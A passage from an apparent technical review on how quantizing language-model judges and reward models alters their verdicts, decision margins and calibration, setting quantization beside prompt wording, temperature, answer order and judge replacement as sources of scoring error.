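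The 21% figure is weaker evidence about judges than the lower figures, because it comes from conversations in which the models wrote free text, and a judge's task is closer to choosing from a fixed list of options. A fixed judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the text as biased or not, so a flip could reflect new wording or a labelling error. On some of the free-text datasets, only 40 to 55% of the bias changes that Llama Guard 3 flagged were real.

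### Why near-ties change first

Let m be the original judge's decision margin in favour of its verdict, and let e be the amount that quantization adds to it. The quantized copy's margin for the same verdict is m + e. The verdict flips when this sum is below zero, which happens when e is negative and larger in magnitude than m. If e is −0.5, a verdict with a margin of 0.3 flips but one with a margin of 2 does not. If e is +0.5, neither flips.

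Shewale and colleagues turned this into a formula. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, then

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie flips half the time. A verdict flips 16% of the time when its margin equals σ and 2.3% of the time when its margin is twice that. In their tests of reward models, between 89% and 100% of all flips had margins below 2σ.

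The formula also helps explain why quantization changes more of a small grader's verdicts. Among the Qwen3 reward models quantized with NF4, 24.9% of the 0.6B model's comparisons had margins below 2σ, compared with 7.0% of the 8B model's. The 8B model's scores for good and bad answers are further apart relative to its rounding error.

Hua and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure, the spread of probability across the answer options. Responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than those it was confident about. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more responses changed. This is better evidence that uncertainty causes the changes than the correlation alone, although the extra training may have altered the models in other ways.

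Churn therefore depends on which items an evaluator tests, and measuring it on clear-cut items will underestimate it for borderline ones. The Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its relatives changed only a few percent of their verdicts on easy chat questions, but churn reached 12 to 13% on pairs that the benchmark's designers had made deliberately misleading. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports a wider gap for a small model that picks one of several named options. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like its training data and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the unquantized model was close to guessing.

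A wide margin protects small models less reliably. For Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, the formula predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of three to five times σ. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a related problem in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 bits, reordering the options changed the answer in 51% of comparisons for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one, even on the questions that the 16-bit models had answered with the widest margins.

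### Random error or shrinking margins

The argument so far has treated rounding error as random, equally likely to widen or narrow a margin. *Sirius-Tiamat* attributes a different proposal to Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), that quantization mainly shrinks margins. Their paper, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, describes the shrinkage as roughly linear, so each margin loses about the same proportion of its size.

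Proportional shrinkage can't reverse a verdict by itself, but it makes the verdict easier to overturn. If every margin shrinks by 20%, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and the verdict stays the same. An error of −0.45, whether from rounding or a software change, would then reverse the verdict, but it would not have done so at the original margin.

Shrinkage has a more immediate effect on a judge whose verdicts depend on a probability threshold. Suppose an evaluator flags every answer that the judge rates as "unsafe" with a probability above 0.3. An answer whose "unsafe" logit is 1.0 below its "safe" logit has a probability of 0.27 and passes. If quantization shrinks that gap by 20%, to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.31 and the evaluator flags the answer. With a threshold above 0.5, the quantized copy instead flags fewer answers than the original. An evaluator could correct for pure shrinkage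 by rescaling the logits, but no single rescaling can undo errors that differ from item to item.

The measurements give each account some support:

- Shewale and colleagues found strong shrinkage in their smallest reward model. With round-to-nearest, Qwen3-0.6B's margins fell by about 41%, while the 8B model's fell by 3%. With NF4 the 8B model's margins grew by 5%.
- *HiFA4* (2026), which quantizes a model's attention calculations instead of its weights, reports narrower gaps between the top two options even on questions that every version answered correctly.
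- Almeida Felicio looked at near-tied token choices in 372 combinations of model, text and compression method. In the median case, compression pushed the margin down 50.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as up.
- *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that 47% of near-ties flipped in one model and 51% in another after quantization to 4-bit weights and activations, about what a coin toss would give.
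- *Sirius-Tiamat* found neither pattern in its own small model. Its margins moved by a roughly constant amount, which would favour some verdicts over others.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because shrinkage affects wide margins more than narrow ones. A 20% shrinkage takes 0.4 off a margin of 2 but only 0.02 off a margin of 0.1, so random error can outweigh it among near-ties even when it is noticeable in wide margins. Most flips occur among near-ties, so random error is the better predictor of how many verdicts change. When Shewale and colleagues added shrinkage and a constant offset to their formula, its predictions improved in only 17 of 30 settings.

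"Random" here describes the pattern across many items. For a given item, the same quantized weights on the same software tend to produce the same error each time. Errors from different quantization methods are also correlated. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on web text. If the same is true of judges, checking a GPTQ judge against an AWQ judge will miss some of the items that both get wrong.

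### Churn from 8 bits to 2

Churn usually falls as precision rises. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in about 2% of overall bias scores with 8-bit weights, and in 9 to 13% with the four 4-bit methods. But methods with the same bit count can differ widely. When Dutta and colleagues tested Yi-34B on MMLU, the 8-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 1.6% of the answers that the original had got right, while the 8-bit SmoothQuant copy changed 36.4% of them.

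*The Illusion of Equivalency* covers the widest range of precisions, from 8 bits down to 2, using four models in llama.cpp formats. The table gives its accuracy and kappa figures for ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8-bit | Kappa, 8-bit | Kappa, 4-bit | Kappa, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 62.8% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.4% | 69.9% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
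| Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 71.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 64.2% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The kappas of 0.55 to 0.75 in the 8-bit column mean frequent disagreement, but rounding probably didn't cause most of it. Accuracy differs by 10 to 17 points between the originals and their 8-bit copies, whereas Kurtić and colleagues found average losses of well under one percent at that precision. Going from 8 bits to 4 then changes almost nothing. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, kappa never exceeds 0.17 at any precision, so even the 8-bit copies agree with their originals only slightly more often than chance would produce. A difference in how the researchers ran the originals and the copies, such as the prompt or the scoring software, would explain this pattern better than rounding does.

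The paper's flip rate of 31.8% is also too high. It is 100% minus the 68.2% of questions that both versions of Mistral-7B answered correctly, so it includes questions that both got wrong. Based on the paper's accuracies, about 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, or about 15% in all. The drop in kappa between 8 bits and 2 bits, which was 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the model, is a safer estimate of the effect of lower precision because all the copies ran in the same software.

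### Judges that explain before they score

When a judge writes its explanation before its score, a near-tie between two words early in the explanation can decide the verdict. Suppose the original judge begins "The answer is mostly correct" and the quantized copy, which gives "mostly" and "partly" almost equal probability, begins "The answer is partly correct". The original goes on to list strengths and gives a 4, while the copy lists omissions and gives a 3. By then, each may give its chosen score a much higher probability than any other score, so the margin between scores no longer identifies the items whose verdicts quantization can easily change.

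Long explanations offer many chances for such a split. If quantization changes the top choice at just 1% of positions, a 200-token explanation has only a 13% chance of staying the same word for word. The actual rate is probably higher, because Almeida Felicio's figures imply that 4-bit round-to-nearest typically changes between 4 and 19% of top choices, depending on the model and the text.

Most of these changes are harmless, since many only replace one phrase with an equivalent one, but a few tokens matter much more. *Precision on Demand* (2026) makes this point about school mathematics, where an error in a number or operator directly changes the answer. In a judge's explanation, the critical tokens might be the count of factual errors, the word "not", or the name of the answer the judge prefers.

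The results of Dutta and colleagues are consistent with this account. On GSM8K, where models write out their working, 12 to 30% of answers flipped between right and wrong after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes. On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, only 2 to 4% did. GSM8K is also the harder test, and harder tests have more near-ties, so written reasoning can't explain the whole difference. On MMLU, which is difficult but needs only a single-letter answer, 8 to 16% of answers flipped in 4-bit copies made with the same library.

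This evidence is indirect. Shewale and colleagues read their text-generating judges' verdicts directly from the logits for "A" and "B", without having the judges write an explanation, so their churn figures leave out any effect of written reasoning. An evaluator who wants to measure that effect also needs to subtract the noise floor, particularly if the judge samples its words at random.

At extremely low precision, the judge's explanation can break down. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that 2-bit models often repeated themselves, ran out of their token budget or never ended their reasoning. A judge that fails this way returns no verdict, so the average depends on how the evaluator counts missing scores.

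### Do changes that cancel matter?

Defenders of quantized judges can reply that verdict changes do no harm if they cancel out in the average. The original judge was close to guessing on most of the affected items, so its verdicts there deserved little trust. Shewale and colleagues accept part of this argument and describe churn as instability rather than damage. Quantizing Qwen3-0.6B with round-to-nearest flipped 30.7% of its originally wrong verdicts on low-margin comparisons, compared with 16.1% of the right ones.

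For a large average, the reply is correct as long as the changes don't lean one way. With n items and changes that are equally likely in either direction, the typical net shift is about √(churn/n), which shrinks as the test grows. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use the same quantity to estimate the smallest net change that a test can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, it is at most 2.8 × √(churn/n). At 3% churn, the two formulas give these values:

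| Items graded | Typical net shift (points) | Smallest detectable net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A churn of 3% hardly affects the average over 10,000 answers, but over 100 answers it can easily move the average by two points. The evaluator then has no good way to tell whether the judge has really become more lenient. The −0.6-point difference in the opening example, from 1,000 answers, is about what chance would produce.

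Changed verdicts can also reorder models with close scores on a leaderboard. Suppose two subject models are half a point apart when the original judge grades 1,000 answers from each. If the quantized judge has 3% churn and its changes are independent and balanced, it will reverse their order about a quarter of the time. Hua and colleagues quantized the ranked models, not the judge, and saw rankings change. On the conversation dataset, Qwen2.5-3B moved from fifth-least biased to least biased after 4-bit rounding, and Llama-3.2-1B fell from second to fourth.

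When a developer uses a judge to block harmful answers or remove bad training examples, the individual verdicts matter, not the average. In the opening example, the quantized filter lets through 18 answers that the original would have blocked. It also blocks 12 that the original would have let through, but those don't make up for the 18. At the same rate, a filter applied to a million training examples would let through 18,000 that the original would have removed. Some of these would be the original judge's false alarms, but the developer can't know how many without checking them.

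Best-of-n selection, in which a judge scores n candidate answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one, is especially sensitive to quantization. The best candidates often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the winner. Shewale and colleagues tested this with 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Quantizing the Llama-3.2-1B reward model to NF4 had lowered its RewardBench accuracy by only 0.03 points, but it changed which solution the model picked on 50.3% of problems. Excluding cases where candidates tied for the top score, the figure was 34.5%.

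Most of these switches did not change the final answer, which differed on only 4.5% of problems. The original's selections were correct 0.8 points more often, but the uncertainty range included zero. Six combinations of reward model and quantization method showed the same pattern. Selections changed on 14.6 to 65.7% of problems, excluding ties, and final answers changed on 2.6 to 9.6%. Churn on RewardBench predicted how the six combinations ranked by changed selections somewhat better than accuracy loss did, but six cases are too few to confirm this.

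The consequences of a changed verdict look mild in mathematics because many different solutions lead to the same number. Two essays or two pieces of medical advice don't share a final answer in this way, so selecting a different one gives the user different content.

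## The view that precision matters less than whether the judge was validated

A third view is that the most useful thing an evaluator can do is validate the judge by checking its verdicts against human labels. Comparing a quantized judge with its original shows only whether the two agree, not whether either is right. Every judge makes mistakes at any precision, and the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and random sampling may cause more of them than rounding does. On this view, a 4-bit judge that passes the check is a better choice than a 16-bit judge that nobody has tested.

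*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### Replacing the judge model

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the graded answers fixed and replaced the judge. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The main comparisons covered 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers from LLMBar, 894 pairs from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena.

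On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with Qwen3-1.7B to 61.7% with Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests on neighbouring models in the Qwen3 and MiniMax series. After they corrected for the number of tests, only this step remained significant, on both LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the 32B model scored lower than the 1.7B model, at 76.9% compared with 77.9%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on any dataset.

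The 15-point gain on LLMBar is far larger than the worst loss, 5.5 points, among the 4-bit reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested. The other steps support the third view less, because many of them changed accuracy by as little as quantization does. They also don't show that verdicts stayed the same. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of verdicts that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, so it misses changes that cancel out.

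Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judges, and counted how often their verdicts differed. Each judge marked the same 600 answers to difficult exam questions right or wrong, with the correct answers provided. Changing only the model altered 4.1% of verdicts on average, compared with 2.5% for the prompt and 2.0% for the reasoning effort. Most answers were easy to judge, and all 60 judges agreed on 429 of them. On the 47 answers where agreement was below 90%, the three figures rose to 36.5%, 17.5% and 13.5%.

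Judges with similar accuracy also differed in strictness. All 60 judges were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, although the correct labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, which inflates these figures. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge. In a multilingual test, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge model, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the particular combination of the two. A prompt tuned on one judge may therefore work poorly on its replacement.

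### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two locally run judges score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people who scored the same answers agreed closely with each other, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, but agreed far less with the judges.

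| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus the human average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

Llama-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Its errors may differ in size on other tests, because all the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. Many of those answers were probably poor, and a judge has more room to score a poor answer too high than too low.

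Tiwari does not state the precision of the two judges, but ran both in Ollama, a program whose default downloads are usually 4-bit copies. Quantization may have caused some of the error, but nobody can tell how much without 16-bit results. The experiment gives a good reason to validate a judge, but it can't show that quantization matters less than other sources of error.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap by editing scientific sentences. Some edits changed only the style or format. Human annotators confirmed that the others made the claim broader or more confident than its evidence allowed. The researchers set the decision thresholds of seven judges so that style edits rarely affected the verdict. The judges correctly kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the style edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

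Churn between an original judge and its quantized copy has the same limitation. A judge that gives every answer a 4 would probably have no churn after quantization.

### Rewording the prompt and repeating the run

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for their pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median across pairs was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the verdicts on some pairs split almost evenly.

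Churn between two single runs is higher than this flip rate. If 10 of 50 runs differ from the majority, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs picked at random differ about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. An average flip rate of 13.6% implies churn between 14% and about 24%.

Random sampling probably didn't cause all of these flips. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and many judges favour a particular position. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. When Yagubyan turned off random sampling, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the verdicts on one pair were still evenly split. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in OpenAI's computing system. If the order was still changing, a preference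 for the first answer would explain an even split at least as well.

Yagubyan also tried a reworded prompt on ten of the pairs, and 5 of the 20 majority verdicts changed. Twenty verdicts are too few to estimate the rate of change reliably, and on a close pair the majority can change by chance.

A much larger test separates rewording from noise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 880 items to 25 judges under two wordings of the same instruction, and ran each wording twice. They then subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between reworded ones. The result is the cost of rewording beyond the noise floor:

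- 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages
- 4.5 points for choosing the better of two answers
- 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is factually correct
- 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5

When the researchers merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the last figure fell to 7.4 points. Most of the extra instability therefore came from the number of possible scores. Quantization may likewise change scores on a five-point scale more often than it changes a choice between two labels, since there are more near-ties between neighbouring scores.

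### Temperature

Temperature (T), the setting that controls random sampling, divides every logit before the softmax. If the logits of two verdicts differ by 0.5, the judge picks the higher one 62% of the time at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 0.1. Dividing by T never changes which verdict has the higher logit, though quantization can. But if the judge writes an explanation first, temperature can change the explanation and therefore the verdict logits.

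In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran judges on 500 items at six temperatures, ten times each. The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B on pairs of answers with human labels. Churn is measured here between one run and the next.

| Temperature | Agreement with people, verdict only | Churn, verdict only | Agreement with people, explanation first | Churn, explanation first |
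|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 2% | 59% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 4% | 59% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 59% | 16% | 53% | 34% |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1.0 roughly doubled churn but hardly changed agreement with people, much as quantization can change many verdicts without changing accuracy. At a temperature of 3.0, 37% of the outputs with explanations had no usable verdict. Across judging formats, prompts and models, temperatures of 1.5 or more lowered consistency by 10 to 17 points, but in most cases lowered agreement with the reference labels by only 1 to 3 points.

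Explanations tripled the churn at the lowest temperature, which fits the idea that one changed word early in an explanation can change the verdict. The Qwen judge was an 8-bit (FP8) copy. Li and colleagues didn't run the 16-bit original, so their results don't show what quantization contributed.

### A 4-bit judge trained on human labels

The best positive evidence for the third view comes from a small quantized judge that outperformed much larger models. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) collected answers from seven small models to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Human experts scored each answer from −2 to 2 on six criteria. Wang and Lee then fine-tuned a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B on these scores and compared it with four GPT models that were given only instructions or a few examples.

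They measured agreement with the human scores by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The fine-tuned judge reached 0.577, and the best GPT model, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.246. The gap is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.23.

Part of the gap may come from how Wang and Lee built the test set. They created extra examples by rewording and rearranging the prompts before dividing the data into training and test sets, so different versions of the same graded answer could have ended up in both. The best judge trained without the extra examples didn't have this advantage and still reached 0.438, 0.19 above GPT-5-mini.

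The experiment shows that 4-bit weights don't prevent a small model from learning a narrow grading task, and that relevant human labels can make up for a large disadvantage in size. Wang and Lee didn't fine-tune a 16-bit version, so the experiment can't show how the 4-bit weights affected the model's performance. They also trained a small set of extra weights on top of the 4-bit ones, which can learn to compensate for rounding errors, whereas a judge quantized after training gets no such correction.

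### Quantization beside the other sources of error

The next table compares how many verdicts each kind of change altered. The quantization figures come from Shewale and colleagues' tests on RewardBench.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 to 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reward model (NF4) | 1.2% |
| 16 to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B judge (round-to-nearest) | 6.4% |
| 16 to 4 bits, Qwen3-0.6B reward model (round-to-nearest) | 12.3% |
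| 16 to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B judge (round-to-nearest) | 37.6% |
| Judge model (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 4.1%; 36.5% on ambiguous items |
| Prompt detail (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 2.5%; 17.5% on ambiguous items |
| Prompt wording (Bellibatlu and colleagues) | 3.4 to 18.1 points above the noise floor |
| Order of the two answers (Yang and colleagues) | 11.7% to 32.0% |
| Second run at temperature 1.0 (Li and colleagues) | 4%; 10% with explanations |
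| Second run at temperature 1.0, close pairs (Yagubyan) | 14% to 24% |

The ranges in the table overlap. Quantizing the 8B reward model altered fewer verdicts than any other change listed, while quantizing the 3B judge altered more. Rounding is therefore plausibly a minor source of error for larger judges, but this is doubtful for small ones at 4 bits. The table has no 8-bit row because the direct tests of 8-bit judges didn't count changed verdicts.

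Even this comparison is rough, because each group of researchers used different items. Yagubyan chose pairs that were hard to separate, while every pair in RewardBench has a known better answer. The ninefold gap between Vaugrante and Hagendorff's two figures for judge models shows that the choice of items can matter more than the kind of change. A fair ranking would require varying precision, model, prompt and temperature on the same items, and none of these studies did that.

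### When a small new error matters

Even if quantization is the smaller source of error, it may still affect the result, though the effect can be small. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a judge's scores already vary by 5 points at random and quantization adds an independent error of 2 points, the total error rises from 5 to √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 points.

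A systematic error matters less when an evaluator compares scores over time, provided the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge scores every answer 23 points too high, which was Llama-3-8B's average error in Tiwari's test. A subject model that deserves 50 gets 73, and an improved version that deserves 53 gets 76, so the bias cancels and the evaluator sees the correct improvement of 3 points. If the evaluator switches between the two tests to a quantized copy that scores 2 points lower, the improved version gets 74. The improvement then appears to be only 1 point, even though the shift is less than a tenth the size of the original error. Real biases vary from answer to answer and cancel less completely, but the shift from changing judges still affects the measured improvement in full.

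Changing the model or the prompt partway through would cause the same problem. A careful evaluator keeps both fixed, so quantization may be the only change left, even if it ranks low in the table.

Repeated runs don't solve this either. They reduce random noise, and in Yagubyan's data a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. But a quantized judge's rounding errors are much the same in every run. Yang and colleagues show that voting helps little when errors repeat. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

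Validation of the original judge applies to its quantized copy only to the extent that their verdicts agree. Suppose the original matches human labels on 90% of 1,000 answers, and 3% of verdicts change after quantization. With two labels, the copy's accuracy on those answers must be between 87% and 93%. The limits are much wider for a rare label. If 100 of the answers contain a serious error and the original catches 90 of them, the copy could catch as few as 60 or as many as 100, because all 30 changed verdicts might fall in that group. An evaluator can't set these limits without measuring either how often verdicts change or the copy's own accuracy.

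Evaluators can also switch to a quantized judge without knowing it. Chen and colleagues point out that a service offering models from several providers may send requests for the same model name to copies with different precisions. They fixed the provider for each judge, turned off automatic switching and recorded which provider answered each request. They treat a more heavily quantized copy as a different instrument, though they didn't measure how much the copies differed. If the evaluator records only the model's name, nobody can tell later which copy was validated.

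## Does quantization change a judge's confidence and calibration?

A judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. Quantization can change this probability even when the verdict stays the same, and the change tends to be larger at 4 bits than at 8. Calibration improves in some models and worsens in others. Almost all of the evidence is indirect, and there appears to be no published test of a judge's calibration before and after quantization.

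Quantization can change a judge's confidence without changing any of its verdicts. This doesn't affect evaluators who record only the verdict, but it can change the results for those who report the probability-weighted average score, flag an answer when the probability of "unsafe" passes a threshold, or use a stronger judge when the first one's confidence is low.

### Why confidence can move when the verdict doesn't

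When a judge chooses between two labels, its confidence depends only on the decision margin m:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

If quantization reduces the margin from 2 to 1, the verdict stays the same but the judge's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

Quantization can also raise a model's confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two options before quantization, and 0.95 and 0.05 afterwards. The model still prefers the same option, so a test of accuracy or churn would not detect the change.

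### The top score and the average score

On a rating scale, a small change in the judge's probabilities can change its most probable score, while a larger change can leave that score the same. The table shows an original judge's probabilities for one answer and two ways quantization might change them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.60 |
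| Copy A | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Copy B | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 4 | 3.24 |

Copy A's top score falls by one point, but its mean falls by only 0.14. Copy B's mean falls by 0.36 from the original's, making it harsher than copy A, but its top score is still 4. An evaluator who records only top scores would see a large change in copy A and none in copy B.

The mean also has advantages unrelated to quantization. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because it can break ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the better answer in 69% of those pairs.

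Taking the mean helps less when a judge explains its verdict first, because the explanation concentrates the probability on fewer scores. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers, rescaled to 0–1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. If a quantized copy writes a different explanation and puts most of its probability on 3 instead of 4, its mean will also fall by nearly a whole point. Wang and colleagues didn't test quantized judges, so the claim that the mean is steadier under quantization is based only on arithmetic.

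### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, quantized models from four families to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested them on six sets of commonsense questions. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage, the average probability of the correct ending fell in all four models with about 7 billion parameters, from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA and by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the others. The models' average confidence in the endings they chose barely changed and stayed above 96%.

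LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose by about a tenth after quantization. The error usually rose for the other models and datasets too, but sometimes fell. Confidence changed most on items where the original model had been least confident, which are also where verdicts flip most easily.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, came closer to testing a judge. In one of their measures, a model reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ and with bitsandbytes. On this measure, the quantized copies had higher error in 21 of 24 comparisons. Including confidence levels that the models stated in words, the total was 41 of 48. On the yes/no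 measure, the change in error ranged from a 36% increase for one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to a 2.5% decrease for one copy of Mistral-7B.

These figures are weaker evidence of worse calibration than they appear, because neither of the paper's two error measures isolates calibration. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in every verdict and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its error is 0.42 on one measure and 0.21 on the other. A higher error may therefore mean that the quantized copy got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if its confidence still matched its accuracy on average. The models were also rating model-generated answers, so quantization may have changed the answers as well as the ratings.

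Yang and colleagues measured expected calibration error in eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets. Quantizing to 4 bits raised the error in 58% to 74% of the 72 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the quantization method. Accuracy fell more often, in 76% to 85% of the combinations. The average changes in calibration error were small, between −0.009 and +0.015 for the four kinds of quantized copy they examined in most detail.

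The same study found that quantization reduced the difference between a model's confidence when right and when wrong. The table gives averages over six multiple-choice datasets.

| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.842 | 0.707 | 0.135 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 0.806 | 0.682 | 0.125 |

The NF4 copies kept almost the same confidence as the originals, while the GPTQ copies became less confident on both right and wrong answers. With both methods, the difference between confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong ones shrank by about a hundredth. This makes mistakes slightly harder to find for an evaluator who uses confidence to identify likely ones.

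### When the scoring rule reverses the result

Quantization can appear to improve or worsen calibration depending on how the evaluator computes probabilities. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models sorted 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, such as "methods" and "conclusions".

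The category names are 3 to 5 tokens long, and evaluators commonly score such names by either adding up or averaging the log probabilities of their tokens. A softmax then turns the five scores into probabilities. The table shows the calibration error for two of the models, each with two prompts.

| Model and prompt | Summed, 16-bit | Summed, 4-bit | Averaged, 16-bit | Averaged, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
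| BioMistral, prompt 1 | 0.117 | 0.087 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| BioMistral, prompt 2 | 0.104 | 0.063 | 0.296 | 0.329 |
| Mistral-Instruct, prompt 1 | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Mistral-Instruct, prompt 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 0.148 |

The choice of scoring rule changed the error far more than precision did. The 8-bit copies of these two models stayed within 0.015 of the originals. At 4 bits, BioMistral's error fell by 0.03 to 0.04 with summed scores and rose by about the same amount with averaged scores.

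Both results could be explained if 4-bit quantization slightly reduced BioMistral's confidence. The model was somewhat overconfident with summed scores and probably underconfident with averaged ones, since averaging divides each score by the number of tokens, which flattens the probabilities. A drop in confidence would therefore bring it closer to the model's true accuracy with summed scores and further away with averaged ones. However, Rasmussen and Qin give no interval estimates for calibration error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

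A judge that answers with a single token, such as a digit from 1 to 5, avoids this problem because the sum and the average are the same.

### Score gaps that move before the answer

In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a set of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appeared in a picture, and measured how quantization changed the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". For comparison, they ran the 16-bit model with the image information replaced by a fixed average, so that its answers couldn't depend on the picture.

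At 8 bits, the gap moved an average of 0.9% of the way towards the result without the picture. At 4 bits it moved 7.6% of the way, but only 265 of the 9,000 answers (2.9%) changed. For a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap also moved further at 4 bits, though only by 1.4%.

Whether quantized models seem to pay less attention to the image depends on the picture used for comparison. When Saha and colleagues used a plain grey picture instead of the average one, the 4-bit shift ranged from −4.2% to +0.4% across three groups of questions. They give no interval estimates for the average shifts. The study is better evidence that scores can change while answers stay stable than that scores change in a particular direction.

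### Why the studies disagree about direction

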